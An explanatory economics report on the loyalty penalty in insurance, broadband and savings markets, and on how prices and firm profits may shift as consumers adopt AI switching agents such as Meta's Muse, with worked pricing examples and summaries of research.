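# How firms respond when AI agents remove the loyalty penalty

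## What the loyalty penalty is and what AI agents change

The loyalty penalty is the extra amount that an existing customer pays compared with a new customer who costs the firm the same to serve. It occurs in services that people keep for years, such as insurance, broadband, mobile phone contracts and mortgages. In savings accounts, it takes the form of a lower interest rate for existing customers than for new ones. *Tackling the loyalty penalty* (2018), a report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, attributes the penalty to suppliers charging more to existing customers whom they think unlikely to switch. AI agents can now compare offers and do much of the switching for a customer, which makes that assumption riskier.

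In a made-up example, two neighbours have identical houses and the same insurer, and covering either house costs the insurer £300 a year. The insurer charges new customers an introductory price of £250. Each year after that, it charges them a renewal price £40 higher than the year before, so they pay £290, £330, £370 and then £410. One neighbour is in a fifth year with the insurer and pays £410. The other joined this week and pays £250 for the same cover, so the loyalty penalty is £160. Over five years the first neighbour has paid £1,650, against £1,250 for someone who got the introductory price every year.

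Price walking is raising a customer's price year after year because they keep renewing. Loyalty penalties usually build up this way, though a firm can also create one in a single step, when a discount ends. In a later update, the CMA compared longstanding customers both with new customers and with people who renegotiate their deal, so a customer who haggles may avoid the penalty without leaving. This matters because AI agents can haggle as well as switch providers.

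### Price differences that are not a penalty

If the fifth-year neighbour had claimed twice for burst pipes, the insurer would expect to pay out more on that house, and a higher premium would reflect that risk. Rising building costs would also push up the renewal price, but they would push up the introductory price by about as much. A customer pays a loyalty penalty if the renewal price is higher than what the same firm would charge, on the same day, a new customer with the same house and claims history.

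Brand preference is harder to separate from the loyalty penalty. A customer who knows of a cheaper rival but stays because their insurer once settled a claim quickly is getting something for the extra money. New customers also pay a premium for reputation, so it appears as a price gap between firms, whereas the loyalty penalty is a gap between what one firm charges new and existing customers. In practice the two mix, because a customer's attachment gives the firm room to raise the renewal price, and software that compares only prices cannot distinguish attachment from inertia.

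Some consumer advocates also defend part of the gap. In its evidence to the authority, *CMA's investigation of the Citizens Advice loyalty penalty super complaint*, the British consumer group Which? said that price discrimination, or charging buyers different prices for reasons other than cost, can benefit consumers directly. Which? wanted intervention where companies make it needlessly difficult to shop around, or where vulnerable customers cannot do so.

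### How large the penalty is

The official estimates come from Britain. On 28 September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice sent the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a super-complaint, a formal complaint that the CMA must answer by a statutory deadline. It covered five markets: mobile, broadband, cash savings, home insurance and mortgages. The deadline was 27 December, according to the CMA's *‘Loyalty penalty’ super-complaint*, and the CMA replied on 19 December. It found a total loyalty penalty of around £4 billion a year across the five markets, as the Communications Consumer Panel's *CMA tackles loyalty penalty charges* (2018) reported the same day.

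The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, then studied home and motor insurance. Its *General insurance pricing practices market study* estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, about £200 each, had they paid the average for their actual risk. The FCA published the estimate in October 2019 and confirmed its key findings in September 2020. Adding the £1.2 billion to the CMA's £4 billion could count some losses twice, since both include home insurance.

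The £1.2 billion is also not an exact measure of the loyalty penalty. The FCA compared what people paid with the average price for their risk, while the definition above compares it with what a new customer pays. In the made-up example, if the insurer has equal numbers of customers in each of the five years, the average price is £330. The fifth-year neighbour then overpays by £80 on the FCA's benchmark and by £160 against the introductory price. In this respect, the FCA's figure is too low.

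In another respect, the £1.2 billion estimate is too high, because some of the people paying high prices were not especially loyal. Longstanding customers paid more on average, but the FCA found that loyalty "is not the only issue" (Intelligent Insurer, 2019). The FCA's 2020 announcement, which About Manchester reprinted as *Six million people may be paying £1.2 billion too much*, attributed only some of that sum to harmful pricing practices. The FCA also found that firms do not always offer their lowest prices to customers who switch regularly.

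Both estimates are now old. Since January 2022 the FCA has barred insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones. The £1.2 billion figure therefore applies to British insurance before that rule and is a rough guide to the stakes in places without one.

### What a switching agent can do at the end of 2026

Price walking works only on customers who show inertia, which means staying with a supplier when a better offer exists. Some never notice that the price has risen (inattention). Others notice and intend to act but keep putting it off (procrastination). Others decide that the saving does not justify dealing with the forms, the phone queue and the cancellation procedure (switching effort). Firms need only a good guess at who will stay, whatever the reason, and the FCA found that insurers aimed their increases at customers less likely to switch.

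A switching agent is software that compares offers and changes supplier for a customer, with or without approval at each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can carry out the task itself (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). An agent user is a customer who has a switching agent, and a non-user is one who does not. The best-known product with most of the necessary abilities is Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States.

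Meta's AI agent, Muse, can open a web browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and Meta (2026) listed lowering a bill among its uses. It runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app. It can log in to the user's accounts with stored passwords that the model cannot read. A second program, Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Muse pays with a one-time card number, and it checks with the user before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Most uses are free, and subscriptions for heavier use cost $20 or $100 a month, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

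Meta's Muse agent can also call customer service and work through automated phone menus, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). One user posted that Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another that it had negotiated a lower internet bill. Such posts show that an agent can do these tasks, but they are a poor guide to how often it succeeds, because people whose agent failed have less reason to post.

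An agent would handle the fifth-year neighbour's renewal roughly as follows. It finds the renewal notice in the neighbour's email and reads the new price. It visits other insurers' sites, enters the details of the house and collects quotes. It may then ring the present insurer and ask for a better price, citing the lowest quote. If the insurer refuses, the agent shows the neighbour the best alternative, waits for approval, buys the new policy and cancels the old one. Each step is within the abilities that Meta and ABC News described, although a website may block the agent, as Amazon's blocked Muse.

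Muse spread quickly for a new product. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein counted 2.8 million downloads by late September and noted that people were using it to cancel subscriptions and compare insurance, according to 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse爆火引发金融业担忧* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site. That is about one download for every hundred American adults, but the figure doesn't show how many people switched providers.

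### How much inertia an agent removes

Inattention is the easiest part of the loyalty penalty for AI agents to address. An agent with access to someone's email and accounts can check every renewal date and price change, including small changes announced in letters that people often don't open. The person only has to grant access once.

Agents only partly solve the problem of procrastination. An agent does not put off the search, so the quotes will be ready in time. But Muse asks for approval before it buys, and a customer can put off answering that request just as they would a renewal letter. Standing permission to switch would remove this delay, but software would then choose the customer's insurance unsupervised, and the customer might learn about a gap in the new policy only when making a claim.

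An AI agent takes over most of the work of switching, such as filling in forms, getting repeated quotes and waiting on hold. It can add up an exit fee but cannot remove it, nor can it remove a notice period, a credit check or the engineer's visit that comes with a new broadband line.

Inertia can also keep people from getting an agent. Someone who ignores renewal letters seems unlikely to be among the first to install software, connect it to an inbox and trust it with payments. Early users may well be people who already shopped around, in which case the customers who pay the largest penalties would be among the last to gain. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, pointed to depositors' inertia and technical hurdles as reasons why Muse or another agent would not soon move everyone's deposits out of their banks. Privacy is another obstacle. Getting the most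 from an agent means giving more personal information to technology companies with a mixed record on user data, as Bisaha (2026) noted in *AI agents can save you money*.

### What investors expected

On 22 September 2026, two weeks after the launch, shares of many companies that earn their revenue from regular bills fell sharply, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies ended the day roughly flat. The figures for American financial shares come from Reuters' *Financial stocks fall with AI and flattening yield curve in focus* (2026), and those for the other industries come from 金融界's *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026).

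| Industry | Index or company | Fall on 22 September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance as a whole | S&P 500 Financial index | 2% | Reuters |
| Banks | S&P 500 bank index | 3% | Reuters |
| Brokers | Charles Schwab | 6.1% | Reuters |
| Insurers | Allstate | 5.5% | 金融界 |
| Gyms | Planet Fitness | 9.5% | 金融界 |
| Telecoms | BT and Orange | about 4% each | 金融界 |

The bank Goldman Sachs had already put together a group of shares it thought were exposed, called "consumer inertia". The group includes the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile US, the insurers Allstate and Progressive, the streaming services Netflix and Paramount Skydance, and the travel sites Expedia and Booking. The group lost 2.6% that day and more than 7% over six trading days. Goldman's traders singled out businesses that depend on recurring bills, negotiable prices and add-on fees, and thought telecoms, insurance and utilities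 were the sectors to watch.

Schwab is in the table because brokers earn money on cash that clients leave idle in their accounts, although they don't gradually raise their prices as insurers do. In 鲍's *Agent“重塑”服务业！Muse重燃“恐慌”，金融股“躺枪”*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, the analyst Devin Ryan of Citizens argued that an agent that continuously moved this cash to wherever it earned most would drain those balances. Customers who leave their cash idle earn less than they could, which is the same kind of loss the CMA found in cash savings.

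Banks had other bad news besides Muse that day. Reuters pointed to the shrinking gap between short-term and long-term interest rates, which reduces bank profits, and to doubts about upcoming share listings by AI-related companies. One fund manager it quoted called the selling a "sell-without-regard reaction". Interest rates are a much weaker explanation for the price moves of a gym chain or a phone company, so the case that agents moved those prices is stronger. BT and Orange sell mainly to Europeans, who could not yet use Muse, so their investors must have been thinking about future agents.

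The falls in share prices reflected what investors expected, and are not evidence that customers had left or that any renewal price had come down. Bernstein's analysts thought the doomsday scenarios for finance were too simple.

If every customer of the insurer in the example had an agent that obtained the introductory price each year, the insurer would collect £250 per customer for cover that costs it £300, and no insurer will do that for long. It can raise the introductory price, turn agents away, or quote agent users a separate price. It can also make its policies harder to compare, tie customers in, or pay the agent's owner to send it business. How much of the fifth-year neighbour's £160 saving remains will depend on which of these responses firms choose.

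## Why firms charge loyal customers more, and who keeps the money

The insurer in the neighbours' example charges £250 for a first year of cover that costs it £300. It loses £50 that year and £10 the next, then earns £30, £70 and £110, for a total profit of £150 over five years. Rivals sell the same cover and could undercut the £410 fifth-year price, so it is not obvious why the insurer can charge that much. It may not keep the £150 either, because rivals also want the neighbour's later payments and can offer a cheaper first year to win them.

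Economists explain both with switching costs, meaning whatever a customer must spend, in money, time or bother, to change supplier.

### A two-year example

Suppose that serving a customer costs an insurer £300 a year and that every customer buys cover for two years. A rival that wins a customer for the second year alone would charge £300, because it would have no later profit to make up for a lower price. Shopping around takes £100 worth of time and bother, so the customer stays at any renewal price up to £400. The insurer therefore charges £400 at renewal and makes £100 that year.

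Every insurer can anticipate that £100 when it sets its price for new customers. If one charges £300 for the first year, a rival can charge £290, win the customer and still make £90 over the two years. A third can charge £280. The undercutting stops at £200, where the £100 loss in the first year equals the £100 gain in the second. The customer then pays £600 over two years, which is what the cover costs, so the insurer earns nothing extra.

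Now suppose that insurers do not compete for new customers. The introductory price is £300, the renewal price is still £400, the two-year bill is £700 and the insurer keeps £100. (An insurer with no rivals at all could charge even more. At £300 it covers its first-year cost and hands back none of the later profit.)

| | Full competition for new customers | No competition for new customers |
|---|---|---|
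| Introductory price | £200 | £300 |
| Renewal price | £400 | £400 |
| Loyalty penalty | £200 | £100 |
| Two-year bill | £600 | £700 |
| Firm keeps | £0 | £100 |

The loyalty penalty is twice as large in the market where firms keep none of the money. A wide gap between new and existing customers' prices therefore does not prove that firms are making money from it, and the £4 billion a year loyalty penalty that the CMA found in 2018 does not show how much suppliers kept.

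The effect of removing the penalty also depends on competition for new customers. With full competition, the extra £100 charged at renewal pays for the £100 discount in the first year. If insurers could charge only £300 at renewal, they would have to charge £300 in the first year too, and the total bill would stay at £600. Without competition for new customers, the extra £100 is profit, and losing it would cut the bill from £700 to £600.

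In most markets, firms hand back some but not all of the later profit. If a firm hands back a share h, the introductory price is £300 − £100h, the two-year bill is £700 − £100h and it keeps £100 × (1 − h). The rest of the theory is largely a debate about how large h is.

### Why theory starts from a full refund

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, describe the competitive case in general terms. If a year's service costs the firm c (£300 in the insurance example) and switching costs the customer s (£100), the firm charges c + s in the second year, and competition drives the first-year price down to c − s. The two prices add up to 2c, so the customer's total bill does not depend on s.

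The result holds only if products and customers are identical and firms cannot commit in the first year to a second-year price. It holds even if customers never think about renewal, because insurers still compete for them by discounting the first-year price, which everyone can see.

Real customers stay for more than two years, and rivals usually offer them an introductory discount. Farrell and Klemperer also cover this case. If each customer has an 80% chance of needing cover again the next year, insurers with the same costs charge new customers £220 and existing ones £320. Existing customers can get the £220 price elsewhere, but switching takes time and effort they value at £100, so no insurer can charge them more than £320. An insurer loses £80 on each customer in the first year and earns £20 in each of an average of four later years, so it again makes no profit overall. The loyalty penalty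 is £100, the same as the cost of switching. The two-year example makes the gap look larger than it would be in a long-running market, but the conclusion about who keeps the money is the same.

### Why firms usually keep some of it

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, wrote that customers do not usually do so well, and that switching costs raise firms' profits in most theoretical models. He acknowledged that there was little convincing empirical evidence, though a few laboratory experiments suggested the same.

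One reason is that a very low introductory price attracts people who will leave after a year. At £200, the insurer loses £100 on each of them. If an insurer cannot tell in advance who will stay, it will keep its introductory price above £200.

Another is that an insurer that loses a new customer today can still profit from them later. Suppose an insurer that misses out on a customer this year still expects to make £30 from them, on average, by winning them over in a later year. Winning the customer now is then worth only £70 more than losing them. No insurer will give up more than £70 to win, so the introductory price stops falling at £230 and the winner keeps £30.

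The profit a firm can expect from luring customers away depends on how many rivals are also trying. Taylor (2003), in *Supplier surfing*, studied subscription markets in which firms offer inducements to switch, and found them fully competitive only with three or more firms. With two firms, each customer has just one outside bidder, which has no need to offer its best price. With three, two outsiders bid against each other, and the expected profit on a new subscriber falls to zero. Even then, the loyalty penalty remains as a cross-subsidy, with customers who stay paying above cost so that those who switch can pay below it.

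Firms can also spend the profit from loyal customers on marketing instead of lower introductory prices. An insurer that spends £100 per new customer on advertising and leaves its introductory price at £300 earns nothing extra over two years, but its customer still pays £700. Farrell and Klemperer list excessive marketing among the ways competition can use up the later profit without giving customers a better deal, so low profits in an industry do not prove that its customers got their money back.

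This assumes that firms can charge new and existing customers different prices. A firm that must charge everyone the same, as British home and motor insurers in effect have had to since 2022, has to compromise between charging existing customers more and attracting new ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which large firms charge more because a firm with more existing customers loses more by cutting its price. Their rivals know this, so they have less reason to cut their own prices. But newcomers find it easier to enter because they have no existing customers whose prices they would have to cut.

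The burden also depends on which customers a firm decides to price for. Zhukov (2025), in *Essays on the Loyalty Penalty*, modelled two firms and three kinds of customer: shoppers who compare prices without effort, average customers for whom it takes some effort, and vulnerable customers for whom it takes a lot. When there are enough average customers, firms keep prices low enough to hold them. If there are too few, firms stop trying to keep them and set prices for the vulnerable. Average customers then shop around to avoid the penalty, which takes effort. The vulnerable lose most, but even the shoppers do worse because the introductory price goes up for everyone.

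### Pricing on purchase history

A loyalty penalty can arise even without inertia. Buying from insurer A last year suggests that a customer prefers A, so A can charge that customer more. In *Customer Poaching and Brand Switching*, Fudenberg and Tirole (2000) analysed two firms that use this information, each offering the other's customers an inducement to switch.

In a made-up example, two insurers, A and B, each have costs of £300 per customer. Customers' preferences are spread evenly, from those who would pay £90 more for A than for B to those who would pay £90 more for B. After a first year at equal prices, A has all the customers who prefer A. In the second year, A charges them £360 and B offers them cover for £330. Those who would pay over £30 more for A stay, and the remaining third leave. Neither insurer can raise its profit by changing its price alone. If A charged £370, for example,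 it would earn £10 more on each customer who stayed but keep only 56% of its customers, and its profit would fall slightly. Likewise, B charges its own customers £360, and A offers them £330. The customers who stay pay a £30 loyalty penalty, and they are the ones with the strongest preference for their insurer.

Both insurers make less money than they would if neither could tell its old customers from new ones. In that case, both would charge £390 every year. When they use purchase history, both charge £420 in the first year, because customers who expect a discount offer next year, whichever insurer they pick, care less about the first-year price. A customer who stays still pays £780 over two years, but one who leaves pays £750. Each insurer uses purchase history because it would do worse if it ignored it while its rival did not.

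Some of the customers who leave end up with a brand they like less, which is wasteful. In the working-paper version, Fudenberg and Tirole concluded that a legal ban on this kind of pricing maximizes welfare when tastes do not change. They also found that customers switch less when firms can sell long-term contracts. According to the survey *Behavior Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, J. Miguel Villas-Boas (1999) extended the idea to a market with no final period, in which a new generation of customers arrives each period and buys for two periods.

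A switching agent that compared only prices would move all of A's fans to B. Each would save £30, but some would lose cover that they valued at up to £90 more than B's.

### Charges that customers do not foresee

In the models so far, customers either foresee the renewal price or do not need to. In other models, some customers foresee a later charge and others do not. The best known is Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). The standard illustration is a printer sold cheaply that needs expensive ink.

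Suppose an insurer with costs of £300 per customer adds a contingent fee of £60, which is charged on top of the headline price only if the customer does, or fails to do, something. Half its customers know about the fee and avoid it with a little effort. The other half don't think about it when they buy, and end up paying it. The insurer collects an average of £30 per customer in fees, but competition pushes the headline price down to £270, so it earns no extra profit. Customers who avoid the fee pay £270 in total, and the others pay £330.

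An honest rival could advertise a price of £300 with no fees and warn everyone about the first insurer's £60 fee. But customers who heed the warning do best by buying from the first insurer for £270 and avoiding the fee. The warning sends customers to a competitor, so no firm has a reason to issue it, and the fee survives even in a market with many firms. The loyalty penalty works the same way, with the price rise at renewal as the fee and people who switch every year as the customers who avoid it.

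Gabaix and Laibson assume that some customers ignore the charge unless a firm reveals it, that the rest can easily avoid it, and that firms compete hard on the headline price. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges* (2012), similarly divide customers into naive and sophisticated to study charges such as unauthorised overdraft fees. In both models, the money goes mostly from naive customers to sophisticated ones. But if the headline price cannot fall far enough, firms keep what is left. For example, a bank whose accounts are already free would have to pay people to open one in order to hand back more.

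### Customers who plan to switch and never do

Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, disagree that competition at sign-up makes up for weak competition at renewal. In their model, procrastination stops customers from leaving and also makes them poor judges of the first offer.

The authors assume naive present bias, meaning that customers give anything in the future only a fraction of the weight it would have today, and wrongly expect to be more patient next time. Suppose that fraction is 0.53, an estimate from earlier research, and a customer could save £15 a year by going to £20 worth of trouble once. Switching today means the full £20 of trouble. Waiting a year means losing £15, which feels like about £8, and going to the trouble later, which feels like about £10.50. The total of about £18.50 is less than £20, so the customer waits, intending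 to switch next year, but then makes the same comparison and waits again. The authors calculate that a customer like this would pass up a gain worth $950 in present value to avoid $20 worth of effort. With a much milder bias, of 0.9, the customer would still pass up $218.

When the same customer chooses a new contract, firms in the model announce in advance the introductory price, how long it lasts and the price afterwards. The customer plans to leave when the introductory period ends and so ignores the later price, which firms set as high as they can without making the customer leave at once. A longer introductory period would be worth a lot to someone who will end up staying, but the customer sees it as a short delay before switching, so a firm wins few extra customers by offering one. Firms therefore offer a free introductory period that is too short to make up for the high price that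 follows. In the insurance example, this means h is small.

If customers can switch once a year, the estimated average mark-up is about 90 times what it would be if they did not procrastinate. That multiple assumes a yearly discount rate of 1%, and it falls to about 19 if the rate is 5%.

The result also depends on an assumption about below-cost prices. In the basic model, the service costs nothing to provide and prices cannot be negative, so no firm can make an offer that might lose money, such as the £200 price in the insurance example. If firms can pay cash bonuses for signing up, with no minimum stay, and each bonus is available only once, they compete away all of their later profit, as in the £600 case. If customers can come back for the other firm's bonus later, competition fails again, because everyone plans to collect both bonuses, starts with the firm they like less, and then never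 moves. The second version seems closer to insurance and broadband, where introductory deals are always available.

In this model, easier switching does not always help customers, because it can make them more confident that they will soon leave and so even less attentive to the long-run price. An agent that waits for approval, as Muse does, could add to that confidence without ending their delay in switching.

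The paper tests its assumptions on 3,449 American consumers, surveyed in May 2025 and again in July. In May, people said which of their internet, mobile and streaming contracts they planned to switch or cancel within two months. By July they had switched or cancelled 39% of those contracts, but only 18% of the internet ones. In a separate question, 52% chose a provider that offered three free months but had a regular price 33% higher than that of an otherwise identical rival. Only 12% chose it when the contract tied them in for two years.

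One part of the survey offered people a hypothetical agency, much like a switching agent, that would do all the work of switching. Its fee was an amount that people had named themselves plus 20% of the extra savings in the first two months. The researchers calculated that the offer was worth accepting for at least 51% of the contracts that people planned to switch, but people accepted it for only 23%. Most of those who refused said that it cost too much or that switching was not hard, yet they went on to switch only 44% of the contracts for which they had refused the offer. The offer was hypothetical, so real take-up could differ, and an agent that is free for most uses, like Muse, removes the complaint about cost. But people who believe they will switch by themselves next month have little reason to use an agent.

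### What subscription data show about inertia

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures how much money firms make from inertia, using data from a large American payment card network on what happens when a bank replaces a subscriber's card. The subscriber usually has to enter the new card's details, so that month doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. If all subscribers were paying attention and wanted the service, few extra subscriptions would end.

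In a study of 635,021 subscriptions to ten services, about 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of two months around a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol on the replaced card recovered completely, which suggests that people had not moved their spending, including their subscriptions, to another card.

To estimate how much revenue inertia adds, the authors fitted two models. In the first, subscribers are inattentive and make an active decision in only 18% of months on average. Inertia then raises a service's revenue by 87% on average, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. Subscribers to the most affected service stay for 14.2 months on average, but would stay for 3.9 if they were always attentive. In the second model, subscribers pay attention but find cancelling a burden, and the average revenue gain is 120%. The authors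 think inattention is probably the larger cause, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

These subscribers generally pay the same price as newcomers, so the study measured the value of inertia, not a loyalty penalty. It also takes the number of sign-ups and the prices as given, although some people who know they will forget to cancel will refuse to sign up or will want a discount first. In the insurance example, this is like measuring the £100 earned at renewal without accounting for how much of it the firm gave away to win the customer.

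Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain tested this in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (2026). Between May and August 2018, they randomly varied the trial offers shown to about 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, and others ended automatically. They also varied the trial's length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99), and tracked subscriptions until April 2020. A full subscription cost €19.99 a month for the first two months and €34.99 a month after that.

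Auto-renewal cut the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. The authors estimate that a price rise of about €4 would have had the same effect. Those who accepted auto-renewal behaved much as Einav and colleagues would predict. Half of the people who were still subscribed after the two-week paid trial did not visit the site in the following two weeks. The authors estimate that a subscriber who wants to leave has an 85% chance of failing to cancel in any given month.

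The newspaper's auto-renewal group had more subscription days for several months, but that advantage was gone by the end of the first year. Over the whole period, 23% fewer people in that group ever subscribed. Revenue was ahead by about 2.5 cents per reader who saw the offer, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after 16 months. The firm made money from inertia but lost much of that gain because fewer people subscribed, so h is well above zero in this case.

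Miller and colleagues estimate that a little under half of readers are inert, and that only about 8% of these fail to realise it. This is hard to reconcile with the American survey, in which people carried out fewer than half of the switches they had planned. Differences between the samples explain part of the gap. People who know they will forget to cancel avoid auto-renewing contracts, so those who fail to foresee it are up to five times as common among readers who accepted such a contract as in the whole population. The American survey asked about contracts that people already held. The difference in samples does not explain why 52% of the survey's respondents chose the offer with the free months and the higher regular price, although their choice was hypothetical and the newspaper readers were spending real money.

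It is also easier to go without a newspaper subscription than without car insurance. This publisher let people read up to ten metered articles a week for free, so a wary reader could decline to subscribe. Drivers have to buy insurance, so those who expect every insurer to raise the price at renewal can only look for the lowest bill over several years. To do that, they need an insurer that will commit to its renewal price in advance.

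## How prices change as more customers use agents

Drivers who expect every insurer to raise its price at renewal can switch every year and pay only introductory prices, but few have the patience. A switching agent does most of the work, so as agents spread, more customers will leave after a year and insurers will earn back less of the discounts they give new customers.

### Agents in the two-year example

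In the two-year example, cover costs £300 a year and a customer who stays will pay up to £400 at renewal. Suppose a share s of customers have agents that move them to a new insurer for the second year. Everyone else stays and pays £400, whatever newcomers pay. The same number of people start buying cover each year. An insurer can see whether an applicant is new to it, but not whether the applicant has an agent or held a policy elsewhere last year.

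In an example with 100 customers, 20 use agents. Over two years, the 80 non-users each take out one introductory policy and then renew it, while the 20 agent users each take out two introductory policies and never renew. That makes 120 introductory policies and 80 renewals. Insurers make £100 on each renewal, or £8,000 in total, and with full competition for new customers they spend all of it on introductory discounts. This works out to £67 per introductory policy, which lowers the introductory price from £300 to £233.

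For any share s, every 100 customers take out 100 × (1 + s) introductory policies and 100 × (1 − s) renewals. The chance that a new customer will renew is therefore (1 − s)/(1 + s), and insurers break even when

introductory price = £300 − £100 × (1 − s)/(1 + s).

| Share with agents | Introductory price | Loyalty penalty | Agent user's two-year bill | Non-user's two-year bill | Average bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
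| 0 | £200 | £200 | (£400) | £600 | £600 |
| 0.2 | £233 | £167 | £467 | £633 | £600 |
| 0.5 | £267 | £133 | £533 | £667 | £600 |
| 0.8 | £289 | £111 | £578 | £689 | £600 |
| 1 | £300 | £100 | £600 | (£700) | £600 |

The bills in brackets are what the very first agent user and the very last non-user would pay.

Before anyone has an agent, everyone pays £600. The first person to get one saves £200. Each agent user saves £133 when a fifth of customers have agents, £22 when four-fifths do, and nothing when everyone does. Insurers make no extra profit anywhere in the table, so non-users pay for all of these savings, and their bills rise as agents spread.

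The new-customer discount shrinks fastest at the start, because each agent user collects it twice and never pays the higher renewal price that funds it. A third of the discount is gone when a fifth of customers have agents, and half is gone when a third have them.

Customers have no reason to give up their agents, even as the gain compared with before agents shrinks. When 80% of customers use agents, each user saves only £22 compared with before, but would pay £111 more without one. Each non-user can save at least £100 by getting an agent, so people keep adopting them even though customers as a group gain nothing. If agents charge a subscription or take a cut of the saving, customers as a group end up worse off by that amount.

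The share s includes people who already switch every year without an agent. If they make up a fifth of customers, the introductory price is £233 before anyone uses an agent. If they are also the first to use agents, they save some effort, but prices don't change until customers who used to stay with their firm start using agents too.

### When firms do not compete for new customers

Without competition for new customers, the introductory price stays at £300 and the renewal price at £400. An agent user pays £600 over two years and a non-user pays £700, however many people have agents. The saving comes out of insurers' profit, which falls from £100 per customer when nobody has an agent to £80 when a fifth of customers do and £20 when four-fifths do.

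Most markets lie between these cases. If insurers hand back a share h of the renewal profit they expect from each new customer, and a share s of customers use agents, the introductory price is £300 − £100 × h × (1 − s)/(1 + s). If h = 0.5, everyone pays £650 before agents arrive, and insurers keep £50 per customer. The first agent user pays £500. When half of customers have agents, agent users pay £567 and non-users pay £683. When everyone has one, everyone pays £600, which is what the cover costs insurers.

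The lasting saving is therefore £50, the amount insurers used to keep. For any h, it is £100 × (1 − h). The newspaper that Miller and colleagues studied lost at sign-up much of what it gained from inertia, so agents would save customers little in the long run in a similar market. In the procrastination model of Andre and colleagues, firms hand back very little, so most of the saving would last.

Agents may also change h. Insurers have to compete for a customer whose agent checks every offer, so competition for new customers may grow stronger in a market where it starts out weak.

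### Sign-up costs, renewal prices and new firms

Signing up a customer costs money for advertising, checks and paperwork. Suppose this adds £30 to the £300 cost of cover. Before agents, each customer signs up once, the introductory price is £230 and everyone pays £630 in total. Each agent user signs up twice, which adds £30 to the industry's costs. When half of customers have agents, the introductory price is £297, agent users pay £593, non-users pay £697 and the average bill is £645. When 80% have agents, even agent users pay £638, £8 more than before agents existed.

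Sign-up costs can also bring the renewal price down. An agent user stays only if the renewal price is as low as rivals' introductory offers. Without sign-up costs, those offers are below cost, so no insurer wants to match them. Sign-up costs can push introductory prices above the £300 annual cost of cover, which makes existing customers worth keeping at that price. Suppose every insurer charged £315 in both years. It would lose £15 on each customer in the first year and make £15 in the second, the customer would pay £630 in total, and agents would have no reason to move anyone. An insurer that raised its renewal price to £400 would lose its agent users but make £100 instead of £15 on each non-user, so the increase would pay only if non-users were more than 15% of its customers. Once about 85% of customers use agents, insurers can no longer sustain the £400 price, and the remaining non-users'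 bill falls from about £720 to £630.

The renewal price could also be lower from the start, because non-users won't accept as high a price. If they leave at anything above £350, every transfer in the table halves. When half of customers use agents, agent users then pay £567 and non-users £633, and the average is still £600.

In the long-running market that Farrell and Klemperer describe, non-users leave if their renewal price is more than £100 above what newcomers pay. Without agents, newcomers pay £220 and renewing customers pay £320. With a share s of agent users, these prices become £220 + £80s and £320 + £80s, so at a share of 0.5 they are £260 and £360. Insurers break even at those prices. An agent user and a non-user who each need cover for five years, the average in that market, take out six introductory policies between them, at a loss of £40 each, and four renewals, at a profit of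 £60 each, so the losses and profits are both £240. The renewal price rises as agents spread because customers who switch by hand now get a more expensive introductory offer, which weakens their threat to leave.

New firms affect prices most where existing ones do not compete for new customers. Suppose half of customers have agents and every insurer charges new customers £300. A new insurer that offers £290 loses £10 on each sign-up, but a third of its customers will renew at a profit of £100, so it makes an average of about £23 per sign-up. Others can then undercut it until the price reaches £267, as in the table. Agent users' bills fall from £600 to £533 and non-users' from £700 to £667. Agents make entry easier, since software that compares prices will pick an insurer its owner has never heard of. When everyone has an agent, entry makes no difference, because the introductory price is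 £300 with or without new firms.

A new firm could also promise to charge £300 in both years, which would save a non-user £67 when half of customers have agents. If half of the non-users accepted, agent users would make up two-thirds of the ordinary market, and the introductory price there would rise to £280. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, analysed a made-up car-rental market and found that a new firm with no extra fees would beat the usual contract, which has a low daily rate and high fees, even before any customer had an assistant. But a flat price appeals only to people who expect to stay, and the many people in Andre and colleagues' survey who chose the free months would probably turn down the promise.

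Zhukov suggests a service that would automatically move the most vulnerable customers to the cheapest tariff, with firms competing for them as a group. In the example, insurers bidding for customers they know will move every year would charge £300 each time. Members of the group would pay £600 in total, £67 less than other non-users would pay if half of customers had agents. Like the flat-price promise, the service would take renewal income out of the ordinary market, so discounts there would shrink.

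### Do informed shoppers help everyone else?

In the table of two-year bills, each new agent user adds to the bills of non-users. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, calls this a ripoff externality, in which customers who are not savvy pay for the generous deals that others get. He contrasts it with a search externality, the effect people often expect, in which keen shoppers keep prices down for everyone.

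A search externality arises when a firm has to charge everyone the same price. Suppose two insurers each set one price for new and existing customers. Half of the customers have agents that choose the cheaper insurer. The other half split evenly between the two and will pay up to £400. An insurer can charge £400 and sell only to its own quarter of the market, or undercut its rival and win the agent users as well. If both charge the same price, either can gain by charging slightly less, but once the price drops to about £333, an insurer does better by going back up to £400. Prices therefore keep moving between about £333 and £400.

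| Share with agents | Average yearly price, agent users | Average yearly price, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | £400 |
| 0.2 | £376 | £381 |
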